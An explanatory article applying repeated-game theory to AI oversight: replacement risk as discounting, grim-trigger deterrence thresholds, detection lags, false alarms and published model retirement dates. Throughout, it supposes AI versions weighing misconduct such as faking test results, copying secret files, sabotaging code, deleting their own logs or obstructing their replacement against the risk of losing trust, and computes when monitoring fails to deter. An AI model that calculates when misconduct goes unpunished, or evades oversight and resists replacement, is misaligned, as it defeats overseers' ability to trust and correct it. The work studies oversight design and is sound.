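# AI model replacement as discounting: how release cycles, retraining and short instances affect deterrence in oversight

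## Why an uncertain end works like impatience

AI developers often replace their models, releasing a newer one after some months and eventually switching the old one off. They may also retrain a model that is already in service. This affects AI oversight, the effort to notice and prevent misconduct by AI systems, because oversight relies partly on repeated dealings, in which a system loses its permissions and its work if someone finds out that it has misbehaved. A model that may be gone next month has less reason to protect its standing then, and if it plans ahead at all, it has reason to give the future loss less weight, much as an impatient agent would.

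A *version* is one fixed set of model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model responds. A dated release is a version, and so is a checkpoint (a copy of the weights that the developer saves during training). An *instance* is one running copy of a version, from the start to the end of its session or task. Thousands of instances of one version can run at the same time. The same arithmetic applies to versions and instances, although a version may last a year and an instance ten minutes.

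Game theorists study repeated dealings as *repeated games*. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) defines these as games in which the players play the same game at every step and observe something of what the others did before the next round begins. Each player cares about the sum of its payoffs over all rounds, with later rounds counting for less. The *discount factor* is the weight on a payoff one round ahead, relative to the same payoff now. With a factor of 0.9, a payoff of 10 is worth 9 if it comes next round and 8.1 the round after. The prospect of losing later payoffs restrains a player only if this factor is high enough, so anything that lowers it weakens deterrence.

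### From a chance of ending to a discount factor

Suppose each round lasts a week, and at the end of each week the developer replaces the version with probability h. The version then survives t weeks with probability (1 − h)^t. If it receives a payoff of x after t weeks only if it survives, and nothing otherwise, its expected payoff is (1 − h)^t · x. A perfectly patient agent facing this risk therefore values the future exactly as it would if it were certain to survive but discounted each week by the factor 1 − h.

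An agent may also be impatient in the ordinary sense and care less about later payoffs even when they are sure to arrive. Economists call this pure time preference. Write β for the weight it puts on a sure payoff one week ahead. The two weights multiply, β^t · (1 − h)^t, and the *effective discount factor* is

δ = β(1 − h).

An observer can't tell from an agent's choices how much of its discounting comes from impatience and how much from the risk of replacement. An agent with a weekly discount factor of β = 0.98 and no risk of replacement behaves like one with β = 1 and a 2% chance of replacement each week, as long as both face the same options.

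The continuous-time form is often handier. Cut the week into many short intervals and let the chance of replacement in each be proportional to its length. The probability of surviving for a time t then tends to exp(−λt), where λ is the *replacement hazard*, the chance of replacement per unit of time for a version still in use. If pure time preference runs at a rate ρ, the weight on a payoff at time t is

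exp(−(ρ + λ)t).

When discount factors multiply, their rates add. The weekly probability h and the hazard λ are related by h = 1 − exp(−λ), so they are nearly equal when small. The expected remaining life is L = 1/λ.

A version with a 2% chance of replacement each week and no pure time preference values a payoff four weeks away at 92% of an immediate one, a payoff half a year away at 59%, and a payoff a year away at 35%. A person who discounted like this would swap a dollar due next year for 35 cents today, an interest rate of about 186% a year. If the version's good standing brings it one unit a week of whatever it values, starting now, the whole stream is worth 1/h, or 50 units, where h is the weekly chance of replacement. Raising h to 5% cuts the value to 20. A little ordinary impatience lowers it less. With a time preference of β = 0.995 and h back at 2%, the combined discount factor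 δ is 0.975 and the stream is worth about 40.

### Where the idea comes from

Economists derived this result by studying uncertain human lifespans. Yaari (1965), in *Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer*, studied a consumer who does not know how long he will live. Milevsky (2011), in *Yaari with Stochastic Mortality*, writes the consumer's objective as the expected total utility from consumption, discounted for pure time preference at the rate ρ and counted only while the consumer is alive. Taking the expectation weights utility at each time by the probability that the consumer is still alive. With a constant death rate λ, the combined weight on utility at time t is exactly exp(−(ρ + λ)t). Barro and Friedman (1977), in *On Uncertain Lifetimes*, use a version with separate periods, in which each period's utility is weighted by the probability of living to see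 it.

Experimental economists used the same fact to study endless games, which nobody can play in a laboratory. A game with a known last round creates different incentives, so in 1978 Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan proposed letting chance decide after each round whether there will be another. A continuation probability of δ stands in for a discount factor of δ, and the game lasts 1/(1 − δ) rounds on average. This ties the expected length of the game to the players' patience. *Infinitely repeated games in the laboratory* (Fréchette and Yuksel, 2016) compares this method with others that vary the two separately.

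In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error to collect numerical rewards, the discount factor is usually written γ. Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, points out that one can think of γ as the probability that the game continues after the current move. His programs learned a small soccer game on a grid with a discount factor of 0.9. When he tested them against a random opponent, he reproduced the discount by giving every step a 0.1 chance of ending the game in a draw.

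Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, state the equivalence in its general form by comparing two environments. In the first, there is no risk of ending, and the agent discounts by γ at each step. In the second, the agent does not discount, but every probability of moving from one state to another is multiplied by γ, and the missing probability is the chance that everything stops. Any policy, meaning any rule for choosing actions, has the same value in both environments from every starting point. Policies therefore rank the same in both, so the best policy under discounting is also the best under the risk of ending.

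### When the equivalence is exact

An uncertain end works like impatience only if the agent's conduct does not affect the end, the hazard is constant, the agent values nothing that comes after the end, and it maximises expected payoff without risk aversion. Model replacement probably does not fully meet any of these four conditions, though not every departure from them weakens deterrence.

Developers choose when to replace a version, and may withdraw one the same day they catch it sabotaging code. Suppose misconduct raises the weekly chance of replacement from 2% to 10%. The value of a stream of one unit a week then falls from 50 to 10, and the 40 units lost are a penalty for the misconduct. Folding that penalty into a general discount factor would make the version look impatient when it in fact has a great deal to lose. *Blackwell-Optimal Strategies in Priority Mean-Payoff Games* (2010)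 covers this case. It describes discounted games that stop with a probability that depends on the current state, and relates them closely to priority mean-payoff games, a class from theoretical computer science. A player who can steer between states can then, in effect, choose among discount factors. This can help or hinder an overseer, because a version may prolong its life by behaving well, but also by hiding faults or obstructing its replacement.

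As *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl, 2022) explains, only a constant hazard is memoryless, meaning that a version's chance of lasting another month is the same whether it came out yesterday or has served for a year. Human death rates climb steeply with age, and the hazard for AI versions is unlikely to be constant either, because a version whose successor is already in testing is closer to its end than one that has just launched. When the hazard varies, the survival probabilities still serve as weights, but no single δ describes them, and the agent's effective patience changes as it ages. A retirement date announced in advance is the extreme case, because the hazard is almost zero before that date and retirement is certain on it.

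The derivation also sets the payoff after the end to zero. The same is true in the experiment in *Experimental Asset Markets with an Indefinite Horizon* (Duffy, Jiang and Xie, 2019), where an asset pays a dividend every period and becomes worthless when the market ends at random. An AI version might care about things that outlast it, such as its successor's goals, and the prospect of replacement would not make it discount those.

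Barro and Friedman found that fair insurance can also cancel the effect. Suppose a consumer has a 20% chance of dying before next year, so that next year's consumption gets a weight of 0.8. A fair insurer will take 1 dollar today and pay 1.25 next year if the consumer is alive, because one customer in five never collects. The expected payout is 0.8 × 1.25 = 1 dollar, so mortality gives the consumer no reason to prefer spending now. The discount remains in the consumer's utility, but an equal discount in the price of later consumption cancels it. The same would hold for an AI version only if somebody offered it a similar contract, with rewards that grow with the risk that it won't be around to receive them.

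Duffy and colleagues state the equivalence for risk-neutral agents that maximise expected utility. The version with a 2% weekly hazard has an expected total of 50 units, but it also has an 18% chance of receiving ten or fewer. An agent that dislikes uncertainty about its lifetime total will value its future at less than 50, as if the hazard were higher than it is. In Duffy and colleagues' market, traded prices averaged more than 40% below the risk-neutral value. Diminishing returns within a single week don't break the equivalence. Barro and Friedman's consumer has them, and the survival weights still apply to the utility of each period.

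### When the hazard is unknown

So far the agent knows its hazard. A developer's release plans are often secret or unsettled, however, and a version may have only a rough idea of how fast it will be replaced. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, worked out what follows. If the agent is unsure which hazard it faces, it should average the survival curves of all the candidates, weighting each by how likely it is. Fedus and colleagues reproduce his main case, in which the possible hazards follow an exponential distribution with mean m, so that low hazards are likelier than high ones:

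S(t) = ∫ (1/m) exp(−λ/m) · exp(−λt) dλ = 1/(1 + mt),

with the integral running over all λ from zero upwards. This is a hyperbola, and discounting of this form is *hyperbolic discounting*. Its discount rate at time t is m/(1 + mt), which starts at m and falls.

The average of many exponential curves with different hazards is not exponential, because the curves with high hazards approach zero early. It differs slightly from an exponential curve over a month and substantially over a year or two. The table compares a known 2% weekly chance of replacement with an unknown hazard whose mean is 0.02 a week.

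| Weeks ahead | Weight, known hazard | Weight, unknown hazard | Expected weekly hazard after surviving that long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 1.9% |
| 13 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 1.6% |
| 26 | 0.59 | 0.66 | 1.3% |
| 52 | 0.35 | 0.49 | 1.0% |
| 104 | 0.12 | 0.32 | 0.6% |

The exact numbers depend on the distribution. If the agent thinks every hazard between 0 and 0.04 is equally likely, which gives the same mean, the weight at one year is 0.42 instead of 0.49, still above the 0.35 for the known hazard. For a given average pace of replacement, uncertainty about that pace makes an agent more patient about the distant future.

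The last column of the table reflects the fact that a version's survival is evidence about how quickly its developer replaces versions. Suppose half of all versions belong to developers with a 1% chance of replacing them each week, and half to developers with a 3% chance. After a year, about 59% of the slow group and about 21% of the fast group remain. A version still in service after a year should therefore put the odds that it belongs to the slow group at nearly three to one, and lower its estimate of the weekly chance of replacement from 2% to about 1.5%, even though nothing about its developer has changed.

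Schultheis and colleagues give the general rule for this updating when the prior is a gamma distribution, a family that includes the exponential. With an exponential prior of mean m, the expected hazard after surviving to time t is m/(1 + mt). In the example that equals 1/(50 + t), so fifty weeks of survival halve it. The median remaining life is 50 + t weeks, which is 50 at release and 102 after a year in service. With a known 2% chance it would be about 34 weeks at every age. The mean remaining life is no use here because it is infinite, a result of the weight the exponential prior puts on hazards close to zero. Schultheis and colleagues prove that a steady reward without further discounting then has infinite value too. Either some pure time preference or a gamma prior that puts less weight on near-zero hazards makes that value finite.

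The older version should behave more patiently. Suppose a version can take 1 unit now or 1.015 units next week. When it is new, it expects to lose about 2% of the value of anything it waits a week for, so it takes the 1 unit. After a year of service, the expected loss is about 1%, so it should wait. On this account, deterrence is weakest just after release. But this conclusion depends on the risk of replacement being constant, with only its level unknown. If a developer releases a successor about every six months, a version that has lasted five months is near replacement, and a version that knows the schedule should become less patient with age.

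### Whether an AI discounts in this way

The equivalence applies to an agent that plans ahead and values its own continued operation, or something it can get only by continuing to operate. Whether a given AI does so is an empirical question, and the discount factor that engineers used in training does not settle it. Garrido-Merchán notes that a game theorist reads that number as patience, while a reinforcement learning researcher reads it as a parameter of the return, the sum of rewards that the program learns to maximise. Engineers may choose it to keep training stable, and it applies to each step of a training task. A model trained with γ = 0.99 therefore need not value next month's permissions at any particular fraction of today's.

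To revise its expected life, a version also needs to know roughly when it was released and be able to find out today's date, either from its instructions or from notes left by earlier instances. Its weights stay fixed while it is deployed, so it doesn't remember how long it has been in service.

People can plan ahead, but they follow the theory loosely at best. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, Duffy, Hopkins and Kornienko (2026) had students play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains in the short run by defecting, or betraying the other. The students played against a computer program that they knew would cooperate until they defected, then defect for good. Only 1–3% of them played in full agreement with rational choice.

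## How patient an AI must be for oversight to deter it

The minimum discount factor at which oversight deters misconduct depends on how much the AI gains from the misconduct, how much it loses if the overseer finds out, and how long detection takes. A model version that values next week's payoffs at 90% of this week's may therefore comply with one overseer and cheat another. A small repeated game gives the exact threshold.

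### The oversight game

In each round, the AI either complies or misbehaves. Misbehaving means doing something the overseer forbids but the AI gains from, such as faking test results to save effort. The overseer trusts the AI with work and permissions until it catches the AI misbehaving, then withholds trust permanently. Game theorists call this strategy *grim trigger*.

The payoffs follow the prisoner's dilemma. In each round the AI gets R if it complies and the overseer trusts it, T if it misbehaves and the overseer trusts it, and P if it misbehaves and the overseer doesn't trust it. T is larger than R, which is larger than P. An AI that complies without being trusted gets less than P, so once it has lost the overseer's trust it has no reason to comply.

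Suppose the overseer always learns of misconduct by the end of the round. An AI that complies forever gets R every round, which is worth R/(1 − δ). An AI that misbehaves gets T once and P in every later round, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and collecting the terms in δ gives

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and a payoff of 0 for complying without trust, the threshold is 2/4, or 1/2. By misbehaving, the AI gains 2 now and loses 2 in every later round. At δ = 1/2, the discounted losses are 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 2, which equals the gain. No harsher punishment would lower the threshold, because the AI can always get at least P by misbehaving.

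The same condition has a form that is easier to apply to replacement. If replacement is the only reason for discounting, a version can expect δ/(1 − δ) rounds after the current one, and the condition becomes

δ/(1 − δ) ≥ (T − R)/(R − P).

For oversight to deter a version, the expected number of further rounds must be at least the one-round gain divided by the loss per round. In the example that ratio is 1, so a version would comply even if it faced a 50% chance of replacement after every round. This requirement is lenient, but it depends heavily on the assumption that the overseer discovers noncompliance within one round.

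### What follows from the folk theorem

The general result behind this calculation is the *folk theorem*. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, call an outcome individually rational if every player gets more than the lowest payoff the others can force on it. If the players discount the future little enough, any such outcome can arise in an equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game. In an equilibrium, no player gains by changing only its own strategy.

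Some of these equilibria rest on threats that the players would not want to carry out. James Friedman's earlier version, from 1971, avoids this problem because players respond to any deviation by returning permanently to an equilibrium of the one-shot game, so nobody has a reason to stop punishing. Grim trigger works this way in the oversight game, as long as the overseer prefers withholding trust to trusting an AI that misbehaves. A developer that earns a lot from a model might prefer to keep trusting it, and a version that expected the developer to relent would have less reason to comply.

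The folk theorem shows that cooperation is possible, but not that it will happen. Friedman and Oprea point out in *A Continuous Dilemma* that patient players can sustain permanent defection just as easily. If a version expects the overseer to withdraw trust however the version behaves, it has no reason to comply, even if it expects to last a long time.

Deterrence can also fail abruptly as patience falls. In one prisoner's dilemma that Fudenberg and Maskin use as an example, the only equilibrium when the discount factor δ is below 1/2 is for both players to defect in every round. At 1/2, many other equilibria appear, including steady cooperation. A slightly faster release cycle could therefore make a large difference to a version near its threshold and none to a version far above it.

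A known last round is a bigger problem. In that round, neither player has any future cooperation to lose, so both defect. They then have none to lose in the round before, so they defect there too, and so on back to the first round. John Nash made this argument in private correspondence that Merrill Flood quoted in 1952. It becomes relevant to AI oversight when developers announce retirement dates. The argument requires each player to be sure that the other is rational. Fudenberg and Maskin show that in a long but finite game, a small probability that a player is irrational in the right way can support the same outcomes as an infinite game.

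The players also need to observe enough about each other. *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information* (Levine and colleagues, 1994) proves a folk theorem for players who see only a noisy public outcome. Its central condition is that deviations by different players must produce different distributions of outcomes. If two AI systems edit the same code and the overseer sees only whether the program fails, the overseer may be unable to tell which system to stop trusting.

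### When discovery takes time

In practice, an overseer may take weeks to discover misconduct. Suppose the overseer discovers it at a constant rate q per unit of time while a version is misbehaving, so the average *detection lag* is D = 1/q. A version gains k per unit of time, its *stake*, for as long as the overseer trusts it. Misconduct adds g per unit of time, the *temptation*, until the overseer discovers it.

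A complying version earns k until replacement. Discounted for time preference (ρ) and the replacement hazard (λ), its future is worth

k/(ρ + λ).

A misbehaving version earns k + g, but discovery can now end the stream as well as replacement. The detection rate therefore joins the discount rate, and its future is worth

(k + g)/(ρ + λ + q).

Compliance pays if k(ρ + λ + q) ≥ (k + g)(ρ + λ). The term k(ρ + λ) appears on both sides and cancels, leaving

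kq ≥ g(ρ + λ).

Economists know this condition from the labour market. Shapiro and Stiglitz (1984), in *Equilibrium Unemployment as a Worker Discipline Device*, studied workers who can shirk, and employers who catch shirkers at a rate q and fire them. Workers also lose their jobs at a rate b for unrelated reasons, such as relocation. A worker prefers not to shirk if the wage w satisfies

w ≥ rV + (r + b + q)e/q,

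where e is the cost of effort, r is the worker's discount rate and V is the value of being unemployed. Multiplying by q and rearranging gives q(w − e − rV) ≥ e(r + b), which has the same form as the condition for the AI.

| In the labour market | In the oversight game |
|---|---|
| Effort that a shirker saves, e | Temptation, g |
| What the job pays beyond effort and the value of unemployment, w − e − rV | Stake, k |
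| Job loss for unrelated reasons, b | Replacement hazard, λ |
| Discount rate, r | Pure time preference, ρ |
| Rate of catching shirkers, q | Detection rate, q |

Shapiro and Stiglitz explain that a higher job separation rate, b, requires a higher wage because a worker who will have to leave soon anyway "might as well cheat on the firm". An employer with high turnover can compensate by paying more or monitoring better. Similarly, if AI versions last half as long, an overseer can restore deterrence by doubling the stake or halving the detection lag.

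Their model also shows why withdrawing trust permanently matters. If a fired worker could find an equally good job immediately, firing would be no penalty and everyone would shirk. If an overseer restores withdrawn trust at a rate a, the condition becomes kq ≥ g(ρ + λ + a), so increasing a weakens deterrence exactly as much as an equal increase in the replacement hazard.

### The running example

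If a version has no pure time preference, only λ remains on the right-hand side. Writing λ as 1/L and q as 1/D gives

D/L ≤ k/g.

Oversight deters the AI only if the average detection lag, as a fraction of the AI's expected remaining life, is at most the stake divided by the temptation. In the running example, the stake is k = 1 and the temptation is g = 4, so the lag can be at most a quarter of the expected remaining life. These payoffs are illustrative and were not measured in a real system.

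If a version has an expected life of 50 weeks, complying is worth 50 units to it. With an average detection lag of 5 weeks, misbehaving is worth 5/(0.02 + 0.2), or about 23 units, so it complies. With a lag of 25 weeks, misbehaving is worth about 83 units, so it misbehaves. The break-even lag is 12.5 weeks. A pure time preference of 0.5% a week would reduce it to 10 weeks.

The limit moves in inverse proportion to the temptation:

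| Temptation g (with k = 1) | Largest D/L | Longest lag, 50-week life | Longest lag, 10-week life | Chance of discovery before replacement, at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 100 weeks | 20 weeks | 33% |
| 1 | 1 | 50 weeks | 10 weeks | 50% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 25 weeks | 5 weeks | 67% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 12.5 weeks | 2.5 weeks | 80% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 5 weeks | 1 week | 91% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 3.5 days | 17 hours | 99% |

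The last column assumes that discovery and replacement each occur at a constant rate. Discovery then comes before replacement with probability q/(q + λ), which equals L/(L + D). In the running example, a version complies only if this probability is at least 80%. A version with little to gain from not complying may comply even if the overseer probably wouldn't catch it before it was replaced.

All this concerns misconduct that pays for as long as it continues. Some misconduct, such as copying a secret file, pays once. Suppose a single act brings a gain of G and the overseer discovers it after an average lag of D. The expected loss is the value of the version's remaining life, kL, multiplied by the chance of discovery before replacement, so the act is not worthwhile if

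kL · L/(L + D) ≥ G.

With a 50-week life and a 12.5-week lag, the expected loss from a single act is 40 units. Dividing both by five leaves D/L at a quarter, so the version still has no reason to start ongoing misconduct, but the expected loss from a single act falls to 8 units. Faster detection can therefore fully offset shorter lives when misconduct yields a steady gain, but not when it yields a large one-off gain, because the version loses only kL even if it is discovered immediately.

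### Which unit of time to use

A model may answer a million requests a day. If its expected life is 50 weeks, that is 350 million requests, and the chance of replacement before the next one is about 1 in 350 million. Its discount factor per request is therefore roughly 0.999999997. This is well above a threshold of 1/2, or even 0.8, so the model looks almost perfectly patient.

The comparison is wrong because the simple threshold applies only if the overseer learns what happened in one round before the next begins. If misconduct takes 25 weeks to discover, the model answers another 175 million requests in the meantime. The discount factor must therefore cover the whole detection lag. On average it is q/(q + λ), or 0.67 here, which is below the 0.8 that the running example requires.

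This 0.8 is the threshold from the simple game. Substituting g for T − R and k for R − P turns the formula (T − R)/(T − P) into g/(g + k), which is 4/5. A "round" should therefore last as long as the overseer takes to find out. The choice of unit makes no difference in continuous time, because measuring per request instead of per week divides k, g, q and λ by the same number, so both sides of kq ≥ gλ shrink by the same factor.

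Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, distinguish three changes that a single discount factor combines. Players may become more patient, change their actions more often, or receive reports sooner. These changes are equivalent under perfect monitoring, but they need to be analysed separately when monitoring is imperfect, partly because a report that covers a shorter period contains less evidence. An overseer who judges a model on one day's logs will mistake more accidents for misconduct than one who waits for a month's logs.

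False alarms weaken deterrence. Suppose the overseer wrongly withdraws trust at a rate f, whether or not the version is misbehaving. Both streams then end sooner, and the condition becomes kq ≥ g(ρ + λ + f). In the running example, a version with a 50-week life and a 10-week detection lag does better by complying when there are no false alarms. A false-alarm rate of 1% a week raises the combined hazard from 2% to 3% and cuts the longest lag that still deters misconduct to 8.3 weeks, so the same version now misbehaves. Lowering the standard of evidence to catch misconduct sooner can therefore weaken deterrence by causing more false alarms.

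The alternative is to wait before responding. Fudenberg, Ishii and Kominers (2013), in *Delayed-Response Strategies in Repeated Games with Observation Lags*, extend the folk theorem to games in which information about the other players arrives after random delays. In their equilibria, players wait to respond until all the relevant signals have very probably arrived. Late information therefore doesn't rule out cooperation among sufficiently patient players. But waiting uses up some of the version's remaining life, and a version with a high replacement hazard may not be patient enough for a delayed response to deter it.

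The spread of the lags has a smaller effect. If discovery always took D weeks, a version with a 50-week life would comply only if D were at most 50 × ln(1.25), or 11.2 weeks. With random lags, as in the running example, the limit on the average lag is 12.5 weeks, because early discoveries add more to the expected penalty than equally late ones take away.

### Replacement and removal for misconduct

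Removing a model for misconduct is a penalty, so it counts toward k. Only replacement that happens regardless of conduct raises λ. Frequent withdrawals therefore do not necessarily weaken a developer's deterrence.

Suppose one developer replaces 2% of its versions each week regardless of their behavior, and also switches off any version it catches misbehaving. A second developer only switches off versions it catches misbehaving. If many of the second developer's versions misbehave, an outsider may count more withdrawals there than at the first, even though a compliant version is never withdrawn at the second and lasts an average of 50 weeks at the first.

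Shapiro and Stiglitz make the same distinction. Their b is the rate at which workers leave for reasons unrelated to shirking, while firing for shirking enters only through q, the rate at which shirkers are caught. Withdrawing a model after a false alarm counts toward b, even if the developer calls it a punishment, because the model could not have prevented it by complying.

If the version values only what it can get while running, removal is also the strongest penalty an overseer can impose. It gives the largest possible k because it takes away everything the version values, whereas restricting its permissions takes away only part. But if the version is due for replacement next week, removal shortens its run by only a week.

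### When a longer life does not help

Pei (2025), in *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records*, shows that a longer expected life can make deterrence harder when players control the evidence about their own conduct, unlike in the cases discussed so far. He studies a very large population whose members meet a new, random partner each round and play a prisoner's dilemma or a similar game. They see a partner's record, made up of signals from earlier rounds, but not the partner's age. Before each meeting, players may erase any signals from their own records. At the end of each round, a fixed share of players leaves for good and newcomers replace them. His main application is online reviews, which firms may persuade customers to delete.

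A player who can erase signals can always defect, delete the evidence and keep the record it had before. The value of its future therefore never falls as it ages. Punishment can't motivate such a player, so it cooperates only if a good signal would raise the value of its future by enough to make up for what it loses by cooperating. Since that value has a maximum, it can rise by that much only a limited number of times.

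Pei's proof turns this into a bound. Let c be the least that a player gives up by cooperating for one round, and M the gap between the highest payoff in the game and the payoff that a player can always secure. The expected number of rounds in which a player cooperates over its whole life is at most

(M/c) · δ/(1 − δ).

With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, M is 4 and c is 1. Suppose players have a pure time preference of β = 0.9 per round and a 0.1% chance of leaving after each round. They live for 1,000 rounds on average but cooperate in at most about 36 of them, and the average rate of cooperation across the population is at most 3.5%. If they live for 10,000 rounds, the average rate is at most 0.4%. Very short-lived players don't cooperate either, because they discount the future too heavily. At lifespans in between, Pei finds that some cooperation is possible if monitoring is precise, players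 are patient enough, and defecting gains more against a cooperator than against a defector, as it does with the payoffs above, where the gains are 2 and 1.

For that middle range, Pei constructs an equilibrium in which players without a good signal are juniors and those with at least one are seniors. Juniors cooperate with seniors, while seniors always defect, so seniority is the reward for having cooperated. If players live too long, nearly everyone is a senior, and there are too few juniors to make seniority worth earning.

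The result also distinguishes the players' chance of staying, 1 − h, from β, which the effective discount factor combines. Raising 1 − h makes the population older, but raising β doesn't. Pei (2024) notes in an earlier version of the same paper that previous models of such communities treat the two as equivalent because only their product affects the outcome.

Pei's strongest result depends on this difference. Cooperation disappears when β stays fixed below 1 and lives become very long, or when lives lengthen faster than β approaches 1. If players discount almost entirely because they may leave, the same bound allows cooperation in up to 98% of rounds with these payoffs. A model version with no pure time preference, as in the running example, is therefore close to the case where the bound limits cooperation least.

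The assumption about records matters more for AI oversight. A developer usually knows which version it is dealing with and when it released that version, and it can store logs where the version can't reach them. Pei's argument doesn't apply in that case, because misconduct can lower the value of the version's future. The argument becomes relevant if a version can delete its own logs, or if AI agents trade with strangers who see only the agents' reviews. In the running example, a version that could erase every trace of misconduct would have a detection rate of zero, so no finite stake would deter it, however long its expected lifetime.

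Pei's result also holds when players can erase signals only some of the time, provided they can do so often enough. He also considers a platform that wipes the records of randomly chosen players. A wipe shortens a player's effective life by turning an old player into a newcomer. This may prevent the near-total collapse of cooperation, but full cooperation remains impossible.

When monitoring is noisy, a similar problem arises if players can add false good signals to the record, even if they can't remove bad ones. With perfect monitoring, grim trigger still works, because a single defection stays on the record forever.

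### Models that take the discount factor as given

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) presents a model with a similar name but a different purpose. At each step, an AI chooses whether to act on its own (*play*) or defer to a human (*ask*), while the human chooses whether to let it proceed (*trust*) or to check (*oversee*). The human can change the action or shut the system down only if the AI asks and the human oversees at the same step. If the AI plays, its proposed action goes ahead even if the human oversees. Overman and Bayati rule out forced intervention to study what would make an AI defer voluntarily.

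Overman and Bayati's main guarantee covers games in which a single shared function tracks how each player's own choices change that player's payoff. If being asked more often never benefits the human in itself, then whenever the AI gains by acting instead of asking, the human is not harmed. The simplest way to meet these conditions is to give both players the same reward, with penalties for unsafe actions, for asking and for overseeing. In a grid world with lava that the AI had not met in earlier training, this reward cut safety violations from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training. Overman and Bayati also tested the scheme on tasks with software tools, where language models played both the AI and the human.

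In Overman and Bayati's model, the AI defers because its reward already includes the cost of unsafe actions. The grim-trigger overseer instead faces an AI that would gain from misconduct, and has to deter it by threatening to withdraw trust. The discount factor also has a different role. Overman and Bayati take it from the underlying task (0.99 per step in the grid world) and apply it to both players. They write it as γ, while game theory uses δ, and Garrido-Merchán calls this clash the most frequent source of confusion between the two fields.

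Using one discount factor for both the human and the AI ignores that an AI version may be replaced next month while its overseer stays. Suppose the human's discount factor is 0.99 per step. If the AI has the same factor but also a 2% chance of being replaced at each step, its effective factor is about 0.97. A steady reward of 1 per step is then worth 100 to the human and about 34 to the AI. Even with identical rewards, the two may disagree about whether a small immediate saving justifies a later risk, and the proof for identical rewards no longer applies.

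Overman and Bayati give a weaker guarantee for cases where the human's and the AI's values differ by a limited amount. If the difference never exceeds some margin, and the AI prefers playing to asking by more than twice that margin, the human also prefers playing. In this example the margin could be as large as 66, so the AI would have to prefer playing by more than 132. But with rewards between −1 and 1 per step, the AI's values for playing and asking can differ by at most 67, so the guarantee would never apply.

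*Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) also takes discount factors as given, though each language-model agent has its own. Kang argues that an agent that predicts only its opponent's next move and picks the best immediate response should generally fail to sustain cooperation that depends on future payoffs. His simulations with a small open model supported this. The threshold kq ≥ g(ρ + λ) has no bearing on such an agent's behaviour, because the agent never compares the two payoff streams from which the threshold is derived.

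## Public models with announced retirement dates

In the running example, a version has an expected life of 50 weeks. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has recently kept versions in service slightly longer, for about 400 days, but it tends to release a newer version of the same line after only about 60 days. The 400 days end at *retirement*, when customers can no longer use a version through the developer's standard service. The 60 days end at *supersession*, when the developer releases a newer version while the older one is still available. Whether a version should treat retirement or supersession as its end depends on what it values.

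### How long versions stay in service

Developers announce retirements in advance so that business customers have time to change their software. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and OpenAI's *Deprecations* list retirement dates for the API, the interface through which customers' programs send requests to a model. The public software-lifetime tracker endoflife.date and the research institute Epoch AI give the same launch dates for GPT-5 and all four Claude versions in the table below. The date in a model's name can differ from its launch date, as with Claude Opus 4.5, which is dated 1 November 2025 but was released on 24 November.

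The Google dates come from Google's *Gemini deprecations* and release notes. For the last two months of 2026, they come from Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which republishes those notes. Google often ends a version by *rerouting* requests for the old name to a newer model.

| Version | Launch | End of standard service | Days in service | Days of notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 22 May 2025 | 15 June 2026 | 389 | 62 |
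| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 365 | 61 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 427 | 61 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 22 January 2027 (planned) | 424 | 60 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 (planned) | 491 | 183 |
| GPT-4, March 2023 version | 14 March 2023 | 26 March 2026 | 1,108 | 181 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 13 June 2023 | 23 October 2026 | 1,228 | 184 |
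| GPT-5.3 Chat | 3 March 2026 | 10 August 2026 | 160 | 94 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 February 2025 | 1 June 2026 | 481 | 103 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 June 2025 | 1 December 2026 | 532 | 29 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 142 | None in the release notes |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 56 | None in the release notes |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | 15 December 2026 (planned) | 63 | 14 |

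GPT-4 has two rows because OpenAI sold two sets of weights under that name. The name lasted 1,319 days, longer than either version. OpenAI's *GPT-4 API general availability* explains that developers had to request access at first. GPT-5.3 Chat's API name is an alias whose weights OpenAI can change, so 160 days is an upper limit for any one version behind it.

### Why a simple average misleads

Endoflife.date lists 28 versions that Anthropic released between the launch of Claude 3 in March 2024 and 3 December 2026. By that date, Anthropic had retired 11 of them, after an average of 475 days. The other 17 were still in service, at an average age of 169 days. Counting those ages as complete lifetimes would lower the average to 289 days, which is too low.

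Leaving the 17 out doesn't solve the problem, because it biases the average toward short lifetimes. Among versions launched in the past 400 days, only those that lasted less than 400 days can have been retired already. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, was 414 days old on 3 December, and Anthropic had not given notice of its retirement. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice, so the model should last at least 474 days, but an average of completed lifetimes excludes it.

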